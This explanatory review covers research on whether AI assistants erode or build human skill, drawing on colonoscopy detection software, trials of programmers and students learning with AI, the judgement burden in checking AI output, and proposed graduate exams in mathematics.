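Patients could benefit from the software even if the Polish fall is real. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors using such software found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. If a hospital's detection rate rises eight points when the software is on and falls six when it is off, the hospital finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses the software in more than 43% of colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in the trials' comparison groups had also lost skill. If that explained six of the eight points, the threshold would rise to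 75%.

#### Experts who use assistants

Evidence on experts who use general-purpose assistants or similar writing tools is thinner. Autor and colleagues ran a trial in which patent lawyers used a tool that drafts and criticises patent claims, which Autor registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that senior lawyers who had used the tool did better on later work without it, while junior lawyers did not. The senior lawyers' result is the opposite of deskilling, but the trial was due to run for less than eight months, which is too short to show what happens over a career.

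Assistance can also affect effort. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people had GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems, then worked on three more without it. They did worse on those three, and gave up more readily, than people who had worked alone throughout. People are unlikely to forget how fractions work over 11 problems, so the drop probably reflects reduced effort rather than lost knowledge.

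### Whether beginners still learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn a new tool less well when an AI assistant helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a random half could use an assistant that would write the correct code on request. They all then took a quiz without AI.

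The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. According to Anthropic, which published the study, the engineers without AI made more errors and probably learnt to debug by fixing them.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how 24 people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

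| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
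| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, as high as the engineers who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. People who had the assistant debug for them were the slowest and learnt the least. Those who delegated everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may already have been more curious or more able. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

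#### Time saved and time spent learning

Contractor and Reyes found a more favourable result in a study of 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference could be due to chance.

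Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but wrote slightly worse ones a week later when working alone. Only about seven students had AI write for them, so the comparison is weak. Students who used AI to explain things kept most of their advantage on the later test.

The two experiments may disagree because their participants used the time that AI saved differently. Shen and Tamkin told their engineers to work as fast as possible. The students had a fixed period, and both groups used nearly all of it, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary school pupils in which AI users' exam losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did equally well. Employees who finish early usually get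 another task, so Shen and Tamkin's conditions are probably closer to a junior engineer's.

Experiments that randomly steer learners towards different ways of using the same tool give stronger evidence than comparisons of people who chose how to use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, researchers steered some learners towards working with the AI, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes, and those learners did better on later tests. The gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, a measure of how much learners' scores vary. In the other two, steering made no clear difference.

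#### Other evidence on programmers and students

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied 55 computing students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or a web search. The students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on the programs, compared with 69% for those who used a web search, but remembered less about the work.

| Recall score | With ChatGPT | With web search |
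|---|---|---|
| Straight after the task | 41% | 53% |
| 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot little over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had learnt less to begin with rather than forgotten more quickly. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which people who hadn't written the code would struggle to recall.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found clear learning gains in programming only when students could still use AI in the test. By contrast, University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that law students who had used AI to pull legal materials together later wrote a better analysis without it. The researchers suggest that AI gave them a better foundation for the later task. That may be different from learning to build the foundation themselves.

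*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower growth in skill, but this was not the case for users linked to the teams for two elite contests. Elite programmers may use AI to practise better while others use it to avoid practising, but other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

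Records from AI companies can't show how often AI use erodes learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that they capture people using skills they already have much better than people acquiring new ones. A junior engineer's session looks productive in a log whether or not the engineer learnt anything. The paper claims only that existing records would be unlikely to reveal large-scale erosion of learning, not that it is happening.

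### Working beyond one's knowledge

With an AI assistant, a statistician who has never built a website can now make one in an afternoon that lets colleagues upload patient data. The site works, but anyone who guesses its address can also download the files. The assistant has let the statistician produce something they can't check, though they haven't lost any skill and were never trying to learn web security.

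Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. In their answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9% described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge that work themselves.

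Many of these projects would otherwise not exist, and a rough tool for one person's use may need little checking. The danger grows when other people depend on the result. For example, the two designers in the employee-attrition study produced notebooks they couldn't explain, which would have been more dangerous if a company had acted on them.

### Who gains more, beginners or experts

Some experiments find that AI helps the least skilled workers most, and others find that it helps the most skilled. The best-known result of the first kind is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's (2025) finding that, in customer support, novices' productivity rose most. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, explain that the assistant had learnt from the conversations of successful support agents, so it passed their methods on to beginners. They also cite a study in which inexperienced online sales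 agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

When Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business mentor, those whose businesses were already doing well improved, and those who were struggling did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. Among users of Claude Code, too, people with more knowledge of the field got more out of each instruction.

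Dang and Nguyen attribute the conflict to what they call the judgement burden, the expertise a user needs to tell good output from bad. This burden is similar to the checking time, *c*, in the delegation condition. Beginners have more to gain because they are slow on their own, but they gain only if they can check the output quickly. The example below is invented, gives times in minutes and ignores failed outputs.

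| Task | Person | Time alone | Time to ask and check | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's question | Beginner | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Answer a customer's question | Expert | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Choose a method for missing data | Beginner | 240 | 305 | −65 |
| Choose a method for missing data | Expert | 60 | 20 | 40 |

A beginner can check an answer to a customer as easily as an expert can, because the customer will soon say if it didn't work. To check a method for handling missing data, though, the beginner would first have to learn the necessary statistics.

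Dang and Nguyen tested a way to remove the burden, in which a teaching assistant on a British first-year economics course checked AI-generated podcasts and study guides before students received them. The share of marks below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than they would have expected without the materials, and about three quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students. This fits their explanation, but no group received unchecked AI materials, so extra revision material of any kind might have had the same effect.

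Colonoscopy fits the explanation only partly. A doctor can look at a spot that the software marks, so checking is easy. As expected, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the software, and the experienced ones didn't improve. But Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the software helped doctors of all skill levels.

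### Skills that people can afford to lose

Defenders of delegation reply that people have given up skills before without harm. Few engineers can still do long division quickly by hand, and this hasn't made bridges worse. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare detection software to calculators and autopilot. They argue that doctors may be moving their attention from scanning every frame to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

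Calculators are a good comparison only for some tasks. Someone who can't multiply 312 by 48 on paper can still see that 1,500 is wrong, because 300 times 50 is 15,000, and that check takes a different and easier skill than the one they gave up. But finding a polyp that the software missed takes the same skill that the software replaced. Losing a skill is therefore safer when people can notice the tool's mistakes without it. A native speaker can safely stop correcting commas by hand, but a programmer who can no longer debug will struggle to tell whether an assistant's fix has removed the cause of a bug. Autopilot is a less reassuring example than calculators, since Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

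A second reply is that people gain new skills in place of the old ones. Many of Choudhuri's developers learnt with AI, and they wrote down standards and context that they had previously kept in their heads so that AI could follow them. Specifying and reviewing work are skills that people can practise directly. It is less clear whether someone can become a good reviewer without ever having done the work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it scored highest, which suggests that writing by hand may not be essential, though there were only two of them.

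Professionals can also keep a skill by practising it deliberately. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. Simulation avoids the extra missed adenomas that come with switching the AI off in routine work. If the software raises detection by eight percentage points, a doctor who switches it off for ten of every hundred patients will miss adenomas in about one more patient.

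The Polish study also raises a problem for this remedy. Its doctors went on doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. Either work without the software was not enough to preserve their skill, or something other than lost skill caused the fall. Doctors working without the software also get little feedback, because nobody points out the polyps they miss. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would provide that feedback.

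### Proposals for training mathematicians

AI assistants can now produce many of the proofs that mathematics students used to write to show that they understood the material. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, proposes that graduate programmes explicitly teach and assess mathematical judgement, the ability to decide whether a definition, claim, proof or computation is sound. Students would still learn the standard theorems and solve problems without help.

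The proposal has different rules for different settings:

- In courses, students may use AI for explanations, examples and code if they disclose it and check the output. Some assignments ask them to find and repair the errors in an AI-written proof.
- Timed qualifying exams, which students must pass before they begin research, normally exclude AI. Perhaps 20% to 30% of the exam tests judgement, for example by asking students to find the flaw in a proof.
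- In oral exams, examiners ask why a definition is the right one, or what breaks if a condition is removed.
- For dissertations, a committee approves the uses of AI in advance, and students must be able to defend every claim without it.

One of Glickenstein's sample questions concerns a sequence of functions that approaches a limit at every point, while the areas under the curves also approach a limit. A student claims that the functions must then converge uniformly, which means that they get close to their limit everywhere at once. The functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. Their values shrink towards zero at every point below 1, and so do the areas, but every function still equals 1 at the right-hand end. A student who had only practised writing standard proofs might accept the claim because it sounds plausible. Glickenstein also asks for a similar statement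 that is true, which tests whether the student can repair the claim as well as reject it.

Glickenstein advises against relying on software that detects AI-written text, and notes that most university policies only tell students what they may do. A rule against using AI on homework depends on students obeying it, while an oral exam changes what they have to be able to do. Glickenstein discloses using AI to organise and draft the proposal, and reports reviewing all the prose and checking the citations.

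The proposal is based on research into how mathematicians read and judge proofs, not on a trial of the new exams. The experiments that steered learners towards explanation give some support to its rules for courses, though most involved much less advanced students. The exams would also take more staff time. If two professors together examine 20 students for an hour each, they spend 40 hours between them, on top of marking any written exam.
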